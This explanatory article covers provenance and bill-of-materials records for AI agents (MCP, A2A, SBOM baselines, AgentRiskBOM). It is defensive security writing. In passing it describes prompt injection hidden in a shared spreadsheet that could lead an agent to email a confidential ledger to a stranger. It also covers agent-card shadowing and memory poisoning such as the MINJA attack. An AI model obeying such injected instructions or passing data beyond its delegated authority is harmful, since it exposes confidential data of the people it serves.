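# Supply-chain metadata for AI agents: component records, data classifications and delegation contracts that travel with a task

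## Delegated tasks and the records that describe software

Supply-chain metadata for AI agents is information that travels with a task and records which software, models and tools did the work, how sensitive the data was, and what the person who asked had allowed. The idea comes from software engineering, where companies that build programs out of other people's code keep lists of the parts and signed records of how each part was made. AI agents create a similar need for records. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions or services outside the model, such as a database query or a mail sender. Agents can also hand parts of their work to other agents, including agents at other companies, and the person who asked may never learn which ones took part.

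### How an agent works through a task

An agent works in a loop. The program around the model sends it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request to run one of them. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks another action or finishes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls each such step a tool invocation, defined as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so a lookup counts as well as a payment.

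The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent connects to its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host, which is the application that runs the agent, opens one client for each server, and the servers offer the tools. The design is meant to keep servers apart. The full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only what it needs for its job.

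Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a client finds and calls tools. The client asks for a list of tools (`tools/list`), and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected input format. Once the model has picked a tool, the client sends a second request (`tools/call`) with the tool's name and arguments. In the specification's example, the client calls `get_weather` with New York as the argument, and the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy. Since the version of 28 July 2026, no session links one request to the next. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, and Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Any information the protocol leaves out of a request is therefore likely to be missing in many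 systems.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers how one agent hands work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file that gives an agent's name, skills, address and login method. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or waiting for authorisation. Messages carry text, files or data between the agents, and an artifact is what the task produced. The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, meaning that the delegating agent does not learn which model, tools, memory or plan it uses. Unrelated companies can therefore connect their agents without exposing their internals, but the protocol gives the delegating agent no record of what carried out the work.

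The A2A project recommends MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for communication between agents, and illustrates the combination with a car repair shop staffed by agents. A customer reports a rattling noise to a shop manager agent, and a mechanic agent takes the job. The mechanic uses a diagnostic scanner and a repair manual through MCP, then asks an agent at a separate business, a parts supplier, whether a component is in stock.

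Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. The delegator is the party that hands over a task, and the delegate is the party that takes it on. A hop is a single hand-over from a person to an agent, from one agent to another, or from an agent to a tool. The delegation chain is the sequence of hops from the person who made the request to the tool that acts. A deployer is the organisation that runs an agent and holds its signing keys, and a single chain can involve several deployers.

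### The quarterly report

A company has to prepare a quarterly report before its results are public. A user gives the job to the company's finance agent, A, which works from an unpublished ledger marked confidential. The user sets three limits: A may spend $5, the report must be ready by 18:00, and the work may go through at most two further delegations. A writes the text and delegates the chart to agent B, which an outside firm runs. B delegates the data cleaning to agent C. C calls version 2.3.1 of a charting tool, and the finished chart returns through B to A.

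The chain has four hops: user to A, A to B, B to C, and C to the charting tool. A to B and B to C are delegations between agents, so they use up the user's allowance. The call to the tool is not a further delegation. If C handed the cleaning to a fourth agent, C would break the limit, and it could know this only if it had received the limit.

Typically, A2A would carry the two delegations and MCP would carry the call to the tool. A would see B's agent card, a task identifier, a series of states and a chart. Because A2A treats B as opaque, B can return the chart without mentioning C or the charting tool.

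Each request in the chain also looks harmless on its own. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. For a current model, that zone covers any request that does not trigger its safety training or violate its standing instructions. They warn that when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, small mismatches of intent can spread quickly because no agent stops to question them. For example, a request to tidy a table of numbers would not trigger C's safety training, and C may never be told that the numbers come from an unpublished ledger.

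### Digests, signatures, attestations and provenance

Software security has a set of techniques for recording where things came from, and most proposals for recording a delegation chain build on them.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. With the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character digest that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello", which differs by a single bit, gives one that begins 185f8db3. According to definitions collected by NIST, the US standards institute, changing one bit produces a completely different digest. If A keeps the digest of the ledger extract it sent, and B still has the file it received, an investigator can compare digests to check whether the two files are identical. The comparison doesn't show who made the file or whether its figures are right.

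A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer uses a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If B signs the chart, A can confirm that it came from the holder of B's key and did not change on the way. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality. Signing a confidential ledger therefore does not stop anyone who can open the file from reading it.

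The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which a forged agent card copies a trusted one and changes only the address, so that the work goes to the attacker. A2A lets the publisher sign its card, and a client that checks the signature against the publisher's real key will detect the changed address. Ghumare adds that the client must still decide separately whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key.

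A signature alone also carries very little meaning. SLSA's *Software attestations* puts it at a single bit of information: the signer and the checker have to agree separately whether it means "we made this", "this is fit for use" or something else. An attestation spells the meaning out. It is a signed statement by a named party that something is so. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a common layout, with a subject that names a file and its digest, and a predicate that makes a claim of a stated type about it. Put into English, an attestation in the example might read:

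> The vendor of the charting tool states that the file chart-2.3.1.zip, with digest 7c1e…, passed a security scan on 3 March.

The file and its digest are the subject, and the scan result is the predicate. The digest identifies one exact file, so the statement does not apply to version 2.3.2. The signature shows who made the claim but not that it is true, since a vendor can sign a report of a scan it never ran.

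Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a component, a piece of data or an output. For software, the main reference is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines that defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how something came to be. A provenance attestation for the charting tool would identify the build service, the source code it started from, the packages it fetched, and when the build began and ended. Because a name like "the main branch" can refer to different code from week to week, the attestation would also give the digest of the exact revision used.

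SLSA cites the attack on Codecov as a case where a provenance record would have helped. An intruder used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location where users downloaded the software. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build and source. SLSA does not cover code quality or producers who intend harm, so a well-documented charting tool could still send its maker a copy of every figure it receives.

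### What a component is, may do and did

What a component is, what it is allowed to do and what it did are separate matters, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. In the charting example, a digest that matches the vendor's published value shows that the file is the genuine version 2.3.1. It doesn't show whether anyone had allowed C to give the tool figures from a confidential ledger. If C held a token, a digital pass that the charting service accepts, then C had some kind of access, but the token does not show what C sent. A log entry for a call at 17:12 records that something happened, but it cannot show that the code was genuine or that the call fell within what the user had agreed to.

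Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether a particular action is allowed. An agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a request. They also ask for two maps of any chain, one showing who gave authority to whom and another showing where information came from and where it can flow. In the quarterly report, the two maps start out the same but can diverge. If C keeps the cleaned figures in its memory and uses them in a job for another customer, the information has flowed into a job that the user's authority doesn't cover.

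### If the ledger figures leaked

Suppose revenue figures from the ledger appear on a public website the next morning. The company's own logs might show that A read the ledger at the user's request and sent a task to B. B's firm, the deployer of C and the provider of the charting tool would have the rest of the evidence, if anyone kept it.

| What the investigator would need to know | Record that could answer it |
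|---|---|
| Which programs and libraries ran at each hop, and did any have a known flaw? | Software bill of materials (SBOM): a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their relationships |
| Which models did A, B and C use, and what data and infrastructure lay behind them? | AI SBOM, which extends the list to models, datasets and infrastructure, with evidence that the named model really ran |
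| Which tools could each agent reach, with what permissions, and what could it remember? | Agent BOM: a bill of materials that also covers tools, permissions, memory and autonomy |
| Was the charting tool really version 2.3.1, and had it changed since someone approved it? | Tool version record with a digest |
| Did the "confidential" mark reach B, C and the tool? | Data label: a machine-readable mark of how sensitive or trustworthy a piece of data is |
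| What had the user allowed? | Delegation contract: a machine-readable statement of the task's purpose, permissions, limits, data rules and required evidence |
| Did any agent pass on more authority than it had received? | The contract as it stood at each hop, checked for attenuation, the rule that a hop may narrow authority but never widen it |
| What did each agent receive, do and return? | Signed attestations of outputs and delegations |

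The investigator would have to read these records together. An SBOM might show that the charting tool contains a library that uploads usage data to its maker. The data label would show whether C was warned that the figures were confidential, and the contract would show whether B was allowed to involve C.

### When permission is checked

Systems usually check permission when they issue a credential or receive the first call, but the work then continues over further hops. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly traces the problem to how MCP handles authorisation. MCP follows OAuth, the standard behind the prompts that ask a person to let an app access their account, and OAuth grants a token to one client. The article argues that when agent A hands work to B and B hands some of it to C, each hop either reuses the original token and so has too much access, or has no token and leaves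 no record.

One of the article's cases resembles the quarterly report. An agent with permission to read first-quarter revenue delegates to a charting agent, which calls an outside rendering service. The figures leave the organisation even though every agent stays within what it takes to be its scope. The case is hypothetical, and its author is also developing a token format meant to close the gap, so it is better evidence of how the failure works than of how often it happens.

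User approval alone does not solve this. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but C's call runs through C's own host, while the user who ordered the report is using A's host.

Surapani and colleagues want a decision at every tool call instead. They rely on complete mediation, a long-standing rule of computer security that a system must check each access as it happens. For C's call to the charting tool, such a check would require information about who asked for the report and for what purpose, how the task came through A and B, which limits still apply and where the figures came from. Model Context Protocol requires every request to include the protocol version, the calling client's name and version, and the client's capabilities. The check at the last hop can use the other facts only if A, B and C have each passed them along.

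## What software and AI bills of materials record

The software bill of materials (SBOM) is the most established of the records that would help after a leak, and bills of materials for AI extend it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes the SBOM as a nested list, in which each component can contain components of its own.

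### From a parts list to a vulnerability alert

Suppose the vendor of the charting tool uses a generator program to make an SBOM for version 2.3.1. The generator can read the source code before the build (the step that turns source code into a program that runs), record what goes into the program during the build, or analyse the finished file afterwards. The results can differ. For example, the source code may allow any recent version of a library, and the exact version is chosen only during the build. CISA therefore asks the SBOM's author to note the stage at which the generator ran.

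The charting tool draws its axes with a library, axiskit, which uses a smaller library, glyphread, to read fonts. With invented names and values, the SBOM's entry for glyphread might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | glyphread |
| Producer | Example Type Project |
| Version | 0.9.1 |
| Identifier | pkg:npm/glyphread@0.9.1 |
| Digest and algorithm | 4be0…, SHA-256 |
| Licence | MIT |
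| Dependency link | axiskit 3.2.0 needs this component |

The identifier is a Package-URL, a standardized name that programs can match exactly. The digest ties the entry to one file. The dependency link places glyphread below axiskit in the tree, and another link connects axiskit to the charting tool.

A company that uses the tool loads the SBOM into a vulnerability management program, which compares the identifiers with databases of known flaws. If a researcher reports that a crafted font file can take over any program with a glyphread version below 1.0, the lookup finds version 0.9.1, follows the links upwards and flags the charting tool, even if the company has never heard of glyphread. CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw in a component does not affect them if the SBOM does not list that component, but this is safe only if the list is complete.

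Ecma International's *Overview* of the CycloneDX format explains that products often include a vulnerable component without being exposed to its flaw, so a match alone does not mean a product is at risk. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement lets the producer tell users this in machine-readable form by linking a vulnerability and a product to a status. Stella Ops' *spdx3 profile support*, the documentation of a software project that handles these statements, lists statuses including affected, not affected and fixed, with fields for a justification and for the action a user should take. The charting vendor might issue "not affected" for version 2.3.1, with the justification that the tool only opens its own built-in fonts. The company could then turn to more urgent alerts.

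The recipient has to trust the producer's judgement, which depends on how the producer expects people to use the product. An agent chooses the arguments for its tool calls as it works. If the charting tool has an obscure option for loading a font and C uses it to load a file from elsewhere, the vendor's "not affected" would be wrong for C.

### The 2026 minimum elements

CISA issued its document on 29 July 2026 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries. It replaces a 2021 baseline from another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* reports that CISA received more than 90 public comments on a draft.

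The new baseline has 17 data fields, nine describing the SBOM itself and eight describing each component. Ten of them are new. The new SBOM fields are the author's signature, the SBOM's own version, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the generator, and the stage at which the generator ran. The new component fields are the digest, the algorithm that produced it and the licence. The digest matters most for an investigation, because under the 2021 baseline an SBOM could list version 2.3.1 of a tool without tying that version to any particular file.

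CISA also expanded which components an SBOM should list. Under the 2021 baseline, an SBOM needed to list only top-level dependencies, so the charting tool's SBOM could have listed axiskit but left out glyphread, which contained the flaw. CISA now says an SBOM should include every component, including transitive dependencies (the components of components, at any depth), because SBOM generators have improved enough to make this feasible. An author may link to a component's separate SBOM instead of copying its contents, as long as the recipient can open the linked file.

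An SBOM's author should now state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 baseline put both under "known unknowns", although a buyer would draw different conclusions from them. A vendor that does not know which version of glyphread it ships has incomplete records, while one that withholds the version could answer a question about it. CISA wants authors to have a process for such questions, and recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential component data. In the quarterly report example, the company would at least learn from a "withheld" entry in an SBOM from B's firm that B relies on something undisclosed, which it would not learn through A2A.

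The author's signature does not show that the contents are correct. CISA's minimum elements do not cover accuracy or completeness, but the agency suggests that recipients look for unlisted components with binary analysis or in open-source repositories.

The agencies added no fields for AI. They reason that AI is software, so the ordinary elements already reveal many of its components. They accept that more information could be useful, such as the contents of model cards and data cards, in which developers describe how they made a model or dataset and what its limits are. CISA refers readers to separate G7 guidance for this information. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) presents the absence of AI fields as a decision to hold off for now.

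An SBOM for agent A could meet the baseline and still contain very little about A's model, because CISA lets authors leave out files that are not code. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, arguably fall under that exception. If an agent runs as an online service, its software may also change so often that a new SBOM for every change would overwhelm both the producer and the recipient. CISA suggests snapshots through a programming interface as one way to keep up, and leaves more detailed rules to future work.

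### Seven clusters for AI systems

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the European Commission, published guidance on SBOMs for AI on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The guidance adds 50 elements, grouped in seven clusters, to the general minimum elements.

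| Cluster (number of elements) | Subject | Examples that bear on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | The SBOM itself | Author, signature, time of last update |
| System-level properties (9) | The AI system as a whole | Components, data flow, data usage |
| Models (13) | Each model's identity, training and limits | Version, digest, the earlier model it derives from |
| Dataset properties (10) | Data used over a model's life cycle | Sensitivity, origin |
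| Infrastructure (2) | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Libraries, runtime environments, tools the system uses |
| Security properties (4) | Protective measures and certifications | Controls against prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security and operating metrics | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

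The system components element lists the models, databases and other software in the system. For A, that would include its language model and the connector to the ledger.

System data flow describes how data moves between components. The group's examples include descriptions from source to destination, the interfaces of external services and multi-agent communication protocols. An entry for A might read "ledger to A; A to B and back, over A2A". This element is the closest to a delegation chain, but it records the routes that the designers provided, not where the ledger figures went on a particular occasion. An entry that names only A2A also does not identify the agent at the other end. A neighbouring element, system data usage, can point to documentation on whether the system's data is used to improve the model and what the interfaces log. For an unpublished ledger, that documentation could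 show that the model's provider keeps a copy of the figures.

The model digest covers the weights or the model file. An author without access to the file should enter "unknown". This will apply to many agents, because a company that rents its model over a network never holds the file. Even when a digest is available, it cannot show that the file produced a given answer, which is a problem for model signing and related methods.

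Dataset sensitivity records whether a dataset contains personal data, copyrighted material, sensitive records such as financial or medical ones, or data related to national security. The cluster concerns datasets from the model's life cycle, and the group gives pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation as examples. If A's SBOM lists "financial records" here, the entry means that the model's developers trained or tested it on financial records, not that A reads confidential financial records during its tasks.

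The group considered adding an element for an AI system's level of decision-making or autonomy. Such an element could help a company judge how much damage a compromise might do, since the same flaw is worse in an agent that can send money without approval than in one that only drafts text. The group recognised that autonomy is important for cybersecurity and expected it to become more relevant as agents develop, but left the element out because different jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. Recording autonomy in an SBOM is also difficult in practice, because a deployer can often change how much an agent may do alone after the producer has issued the SBOM.

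Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs from 2021 to 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that he liked a lot of the clusters but found many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define in a specific, cross-organization fashion". His objection applies to some elements much more than others. Two companies that run the same hash function on the same model file will get the same digest, but if they each describe a model's "robustness" or a system's "intended application area", they may write things that no program can compare. System data flow, the element that would help most with agents, has the same problem because it accepts a link, a reference or a description. The group warns that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient alone and has to feed tools such as vulnerability scanners. A scanner can look up a model's identifier but cannot do much with a paragraph about data flow.

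### Models, data and services in CycloneDX and SPDX

The CISA and G7 documents set out what information to collect, and the file format determines how to record it. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and System Package Data Exchange (SPDX). CycloneDX began in 2017 in OWASP, a software security community, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines its version 1.7. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project, and its version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) divides the format into nine profiles. Only the core profile is mandatory, and AI and datasets each have an optional one.

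In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" and can carry a model card. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example entry for an invented text-to-speech model. The entry names an earlier model that this one derives from, gives a word error rate of 3.2% with a confidence interval, lists limitations such as poor performance outside English, and links to the training dataset, which is a separate component. Investigators who found a problem in that dataset could use such links to find every model in the file that used it.

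SPDX describes a model or AI application as an AI package, with 15 optional AI-specific fields for details such as limitations, training, energy use and safety risk. An author must supply the name, version, supplier, release time, purpose, licence and download location. A download location suits a published model better than one that a provider offers only over a network. A digest is also optional, so an AI package can be valid in SPDX without any link to an exact file.

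SPDX also has an autonomy field, the kind of field that the G7 group left out. The entry is "yes" if the system is fully automated, "no" if a person is involved in any of its decisions, and "noAssertion" if the author makes no claim. The field is too coarse for agents. If a manager approves the finished quarterly report, the correct entry for A is "no", even if A chose every delegation and tool call by itself.

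For the sensitivity of data, CycloneDX accepts any text as a classification. One example in its documentation uses "public" and another uses "PII", for personally identifiable information. SPDX has a fixed scale for datasets, taken from the Traffic Light Protocol that security teams use for sharing information:

| Level | Who may receive the data |
|---|---|
| Clear | Anyone |
| Green | A community of peers and partners |
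| Amber | Specific organisations and their clients, if they need to know |
| Red | Named recipients only |

Programs at different companies can compare classifications more easily on a fixed scale. Free text lets a company keep its own categories, but the next company's program may be unable to determine whether "restricted" is stricter than "confidential". In both formats, the bill of materials records the classification as a description of a dataset or a flow, and the classification does not travel with the data.

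The formats differ most over services. CycloneDX has an object for external services that the software may call. An entry can give the service's address, whether it requires a login, whether the call crosses a trust boundary, and what kinds of data flow in which direction. In CycloneDX's *Service Dependencies*, for instance, a small cloud service exchanges PII in both directions with the application that uses it. A's bill of materials could describe agent B in the same way:

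```json
{
  "name": "Agent B, chart preparation",
  "authenticated": true,
  "x-trust-boundary": true,
  "data": [
    { "classification": "confidential", "flow": "bi-directional" }
  ]
}
```

A reviewer who saw this entry before work on the quarterly report began would know that A can send confidential data to an outside service. The wording "may call" also suits agents better than CISA's definition of a dependency, which requires one component to be necessary for another to operate. A can run without B, so an author who followed that definition strictly might leave B out.

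SPDX 3.0.1 has no profile for services. The first release candidate for version 3.1 adds one, but SPDX (2026) released it in January 2026 for testing and warned that features might change before the final release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists security for AI agents on the roadmap for the second candidate.

CycloneDX also lets an author mark part of a bill of materials as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. Two further values mark it as incomplete because it lists only the company's own components or only third-party ones. A's developers could use these values to declare that they know everything inside A but not everything behind B.

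### Which of this the law requires

The main legal duty to provide an SBOM comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which, as CISA summarises it, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include one in their technical documentation. Trent (2026) gives the timetable in *SBOMs Under Pressure*. The act entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Most of the act, including the technical documentation rules that contain the SBOM duty, applies from 11 December 2027.

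The CISA and G7 documents are voluntary. CISA's minimum elements "do not create new requirements". The G7 group says its elements are not mandatory but that the law in some jurisdictions may already cover certain ones. CycloneDX and SPDX are technical standards, which bind a company only if a law or contract requires them.

CISA advises organisations to state their SBOM expectations in any policy or contract under which they request or supply SBOMs. For the company with the quarterly report, a contract with B's firm is the most direct way to obtain an SBOM for B. The European duty applies to a product and its documentation, so even after December 2027 it would not by itself require B's firm to report which other agents took part in a particular job.

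### An AI SBOM for agent A

The company that runs A could write an AI SBOM for it using the G7 elements. The entries below are invented but typical of a company that builds an agent around a rented model.

| Element | Entry for agent A | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| System name, version and producer | Finance agent A, version 4.2, from the company's own software team | Which tasks A has carried out |
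| System components | Agent program, rented language model, ledger connector, MCP and A2A libraries | What A may do with the ledger connector |
| System data flow | Ledger to A; A to the model provider and back; A to B and back, over A2A | Where the data goes after B |
| System data usage | The model provider does not train on inputs and keeps logs for 30 days | What B, C and the charting tool keep |
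| Model name and version | ExampleLM, release of September 2026 | Whether that model answered on the day |
| Model digest | Unknown: the provider does not release the file | Whether the provider has changed the model under the same name |
| Dataset sensitivity | Unknown: the provider has not described its training data | That the ledger is confidential |
| Security controls | Filter against prompt injection; access to the ledger by role | Whether the filter worked during the job |
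| SBOM timestamp | 1 October 2026 | Any change to A since then |

An investigator could use this file to check A's libraries for known flaws within minutes and to learn that ledger data can reach B and the model provider. The file does not list C or the charting tool. The company could ask B's firm for an equivalent file, but if B picks its helpers while it works, that file might not list C either.

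CISA asks for a new SBOM with each version of the software, not with each task. If A prepares the quarterly report in the morning and answers a question about travel expenses in the afternoon, the same SBOM covers both jobs, although only the report involves unpublished results. Agent BOMs and CycloneDX 2.0 deal with what A may do with its tools. The $5 budget, the 18:00 deadline and the limit of two further delegations apply to a single task, and none of the 50 elements can record them.

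## Bills of materials for agents

Suppose the company runs two copies of finance agent A, named Drafter and Sender. Both use the same program, libraries and rented model, so one AI SBOM describes both. Drafter may read the ledger and save a draft report. Sender may also email people outside the company, keep figures in memory between jobs, and pass work to other agents without asking anyone. If someone hides a hostile instruction in a spreadsheet that both agents read, Drafter might write a bad draft, while Sender might email the ledger to a stranger.

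An agent BOM records such differences. It covers an agent's tools and permissions, how much it may do on its own, what it remembers, when a person must approve an action, what its credentials give it access to, whether it may delegate, and what it logs. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses the term "capability opacity" for the lack of a structured account of these properties. Dutta and Moharir point out that a list of dependencies may show that an agent imports a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval.

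An agent's risk can also change while its software stays the same. An administrator could turn Drafter into Sender by editing a few settings, and the SBOM would still be correct. Dutta and Moharir call this "agentic authority drift". Their examples include broader credentials, persistent memory, fewer approval steps and a new tool that can write data.

### What AgentRiskBOM records

AgentRiskBOM is a file format with ten groups of fields. The entries for A below are invented.

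| Field group | What it records | Possible entry for A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business | Finance team; quarterly reports; version 4.2 |
| Model | Provider, version, hosting, link to an AI SBOM | ExampleLM, September 2026, rented |
| Prompts and policy | Digests of prompts, change control, trusted and untrusted inputs | Prompt digest 91af…; outside spreadsheets are untrusted |
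| Tools | Source, protocol, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | Ledger connector, read-only |
| Memory and data | Document sources, data classification, retention, retrieval logs | Confidential ledger; memory lasts for one job |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, access to code, browser and network | At most 40 steps; no browser |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, riskiest tool tier, approval gates, emergency stop | A manager approves the finished report; delegation needs no approval |
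| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust domains, how identity carries over | May delegate to B; no shared memory |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and memory writes | Logs tool calls but not prompts |
| Provenance | Who generated the file and when, signature, links to other BOMs | Signed on 1 October 2026; links to A's AI SBOM |

The format also covers the scope of an agent's credentials. If A's login gives access to the whole ledger when the report needs only one quarter's figures, an attacker who hijacks A could leak years of data.

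AgentRiskBOM links to an SBOM and an AI SBOM instead of copying their contents. Whoever fills in the record may mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another document. Prompts appear only as digests, because Dutta and Moharir expect that a format requiring companies to disclose proprietary prompts or raw credentials would fail in practice. A reviewer can tell from a digest that a prompt has changed, but not what the prompt contains.

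The memory fields matter because an attack can lie dormant in an agent's memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a hostile document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Chu cites the MINJA attack, which planted entries in agents' memory through ordinary queries alone and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. Such an entry disappears with the job if A's memory lasts for only one job, but if Sender keeps its memory, an investigator may have to examine every earlier job.

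### Thirteen agents, 52 scenarios and 33 changes

Dutta and Moharir tested the format on 13 open-source agents. The agents include coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands, agents such as PrivateGPT that search documents before answering, and multi-agent systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT. All 13 files passed schema validation, and the field groups were on average more than 75% complete for each kind of agent.

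They then compared AgentRiskBOM with three older kinds of BOM on 16 capabilities, giving one point for a native field, half a point for partial or indirect coverage and nothing otherwise. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, ML-BOMs (which describe machine-learning models) 2, AI-BOMs 1.5 and SBOMs 1.

This gap depends heavily on the choice of capabilities, which Dutta and Moharir made themselves. Thirteen of the 16 concern agents, and on those AgentRiskBOM scores 13 and every older format scores zero. On the other three (software dependencies, model metadata and dataset provenance), AgentRiskBOM scores 1.0 in total, the same as an SBOM and half as much as an ML-BOM. Some of the zeros are also too harsh. SPDX has a crude autonomy field, and a CycloneDX service entry can record that A exchanges confidential data with B. Two of the 13 agent capabilities, comparing versions by risk and scoring an agent's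 readiness for an investigation, are calculations a program performs on a file. More generous scoring would narrow the gap but not close it, since a "yes" or "no" for autonomy in SPDX doesn't show which of Sender's actions need approval.

The 52 risk scenarios fall into 14 categories, such as poisoned tool descriptions, memory leakage and missing approval. For each category, Dutta and Moharir listed the fields a reviewer would need in order to notice the risk, then checked whether each format had them. AgentRiskBOM had the fields for 100% of the applicable categories, compared with 10.5% for SBOM-like files and 20.9% for AI-BOM-like ones. The 100% is unsurprising because the same two people designed the schema and chose the fields required for each risk. They also ran no live attacks. The study shows that the fields exist and people can fill them in for real agents. It does not measure whether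 reviewers catch more problems with these files, or whether companies that use them have fewer incidents.

To test for authority drift, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each agent's file, such as adding tools, raising autonomy levels, removing approval gates or switching off logging. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and correctly named the type of each. A program that compares two structured files should find every field that differs, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle harder cases. The test also left the agents themselves unchanged. If an administrator gives Drafter an email tool and nobody updates its file, the program will not detect the change. Dutta and Moharir accept that the format depends on accurate declarations and that incomplete files can hide risk.

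The scoring program rates each agent from 0 to 100 based on its autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, the persistence of its memory and the weakness of its controls. The average was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest score at 71.0. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents again with a different formula, the two rankings agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", only 46% of the time. A security team could use the scores to decide which agents to review first, but the labels need calibration against human judgement.

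The audit results matter most for an investigation like the one into the leaked ledger. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 for the quality of their logs and related evidence, and document-searching agents averaged 21.0. Many of these agents can take consequential actions without keeping enough evidence to reconstruct those actions reliably. However, the figures describe public projects, and a company that deploys one of these agents can add its own logging.

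### ABOM, AgBOM and configuration management

Chu released a schema for an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), with a validator and 12 unit tests, as a supplement to a review of 116 papers on agent security. The tests check that the software works as intended, but they don't show whether an ABOM makes agents safer. In the review, Chu divides agents into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination between agents, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. By that argument, a company that checks agent A's list of tools still needs a separate check on its memory.

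OWASP, where CycloneDX began, includes an Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM) in its Agent Observability Standard. *Inspect with AgBOM* describes it as an extension of existing formats rather than a new one. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, and OWASP is asking for help with the versions for SPDX and SWID, another format for identifying software. AgBOM is closer to a parts list than AgentRiskBOM is. It records details such as each tool's name, description and network address, but has no standard fields for autonomy, approvals or credential scope.

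In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026) adapts software version control to AI agents. Every prompt, tool, model, policy and agent is a separate item with its own identifier, revision number and digest. Nobody may edit a revision, so any change creates a new one. A "release baseline" lists the exact revision of every item in a working system, so a company can rebuild the system as it was last quarter.

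| Subject | AgentRiskBOM | OWASP AgBOM | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Permissions, side effects and risk tier | Name, description and address | A versioned item with a digest |
| Autonomy and approvals | Autonomy level, approval gates, emergency stop | No standard field | Policies are versioned items; no common autonomy field |
| Memory | Data classification, retention, logging | Type, size, search settings, path | No common memory field |
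| Credentials | Scope | No standard field | No common field |
| Other agents | Delegation rules, shared memory, trust domains | Agent cards and discovered agents | Typed links between items |
| Logs | Which logs exist | No standard field | Run-time observations linked to a revision |
| Change | Comparison of two files | New inventory when a component changes | Permanent revisions and baselines |

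ACM also calculates the effects of a change. If someone revises A's prompt for handling confidential figures, the prompt's impact status spreads along the dependency links to A and then to any workflow that uses A. The calculation must stop because an item's status can only become more serious and the number of statuses is limited. Quessadda-Vial shows that, under the model's assumptions, the calculation always reaches the same result. The reference implementation can read configurations from LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three popular agent frameworks. The evaluation tests whether the governance information is preserved when these configurations are translated and whether the calculations are consistent, but it does not cover incidents.

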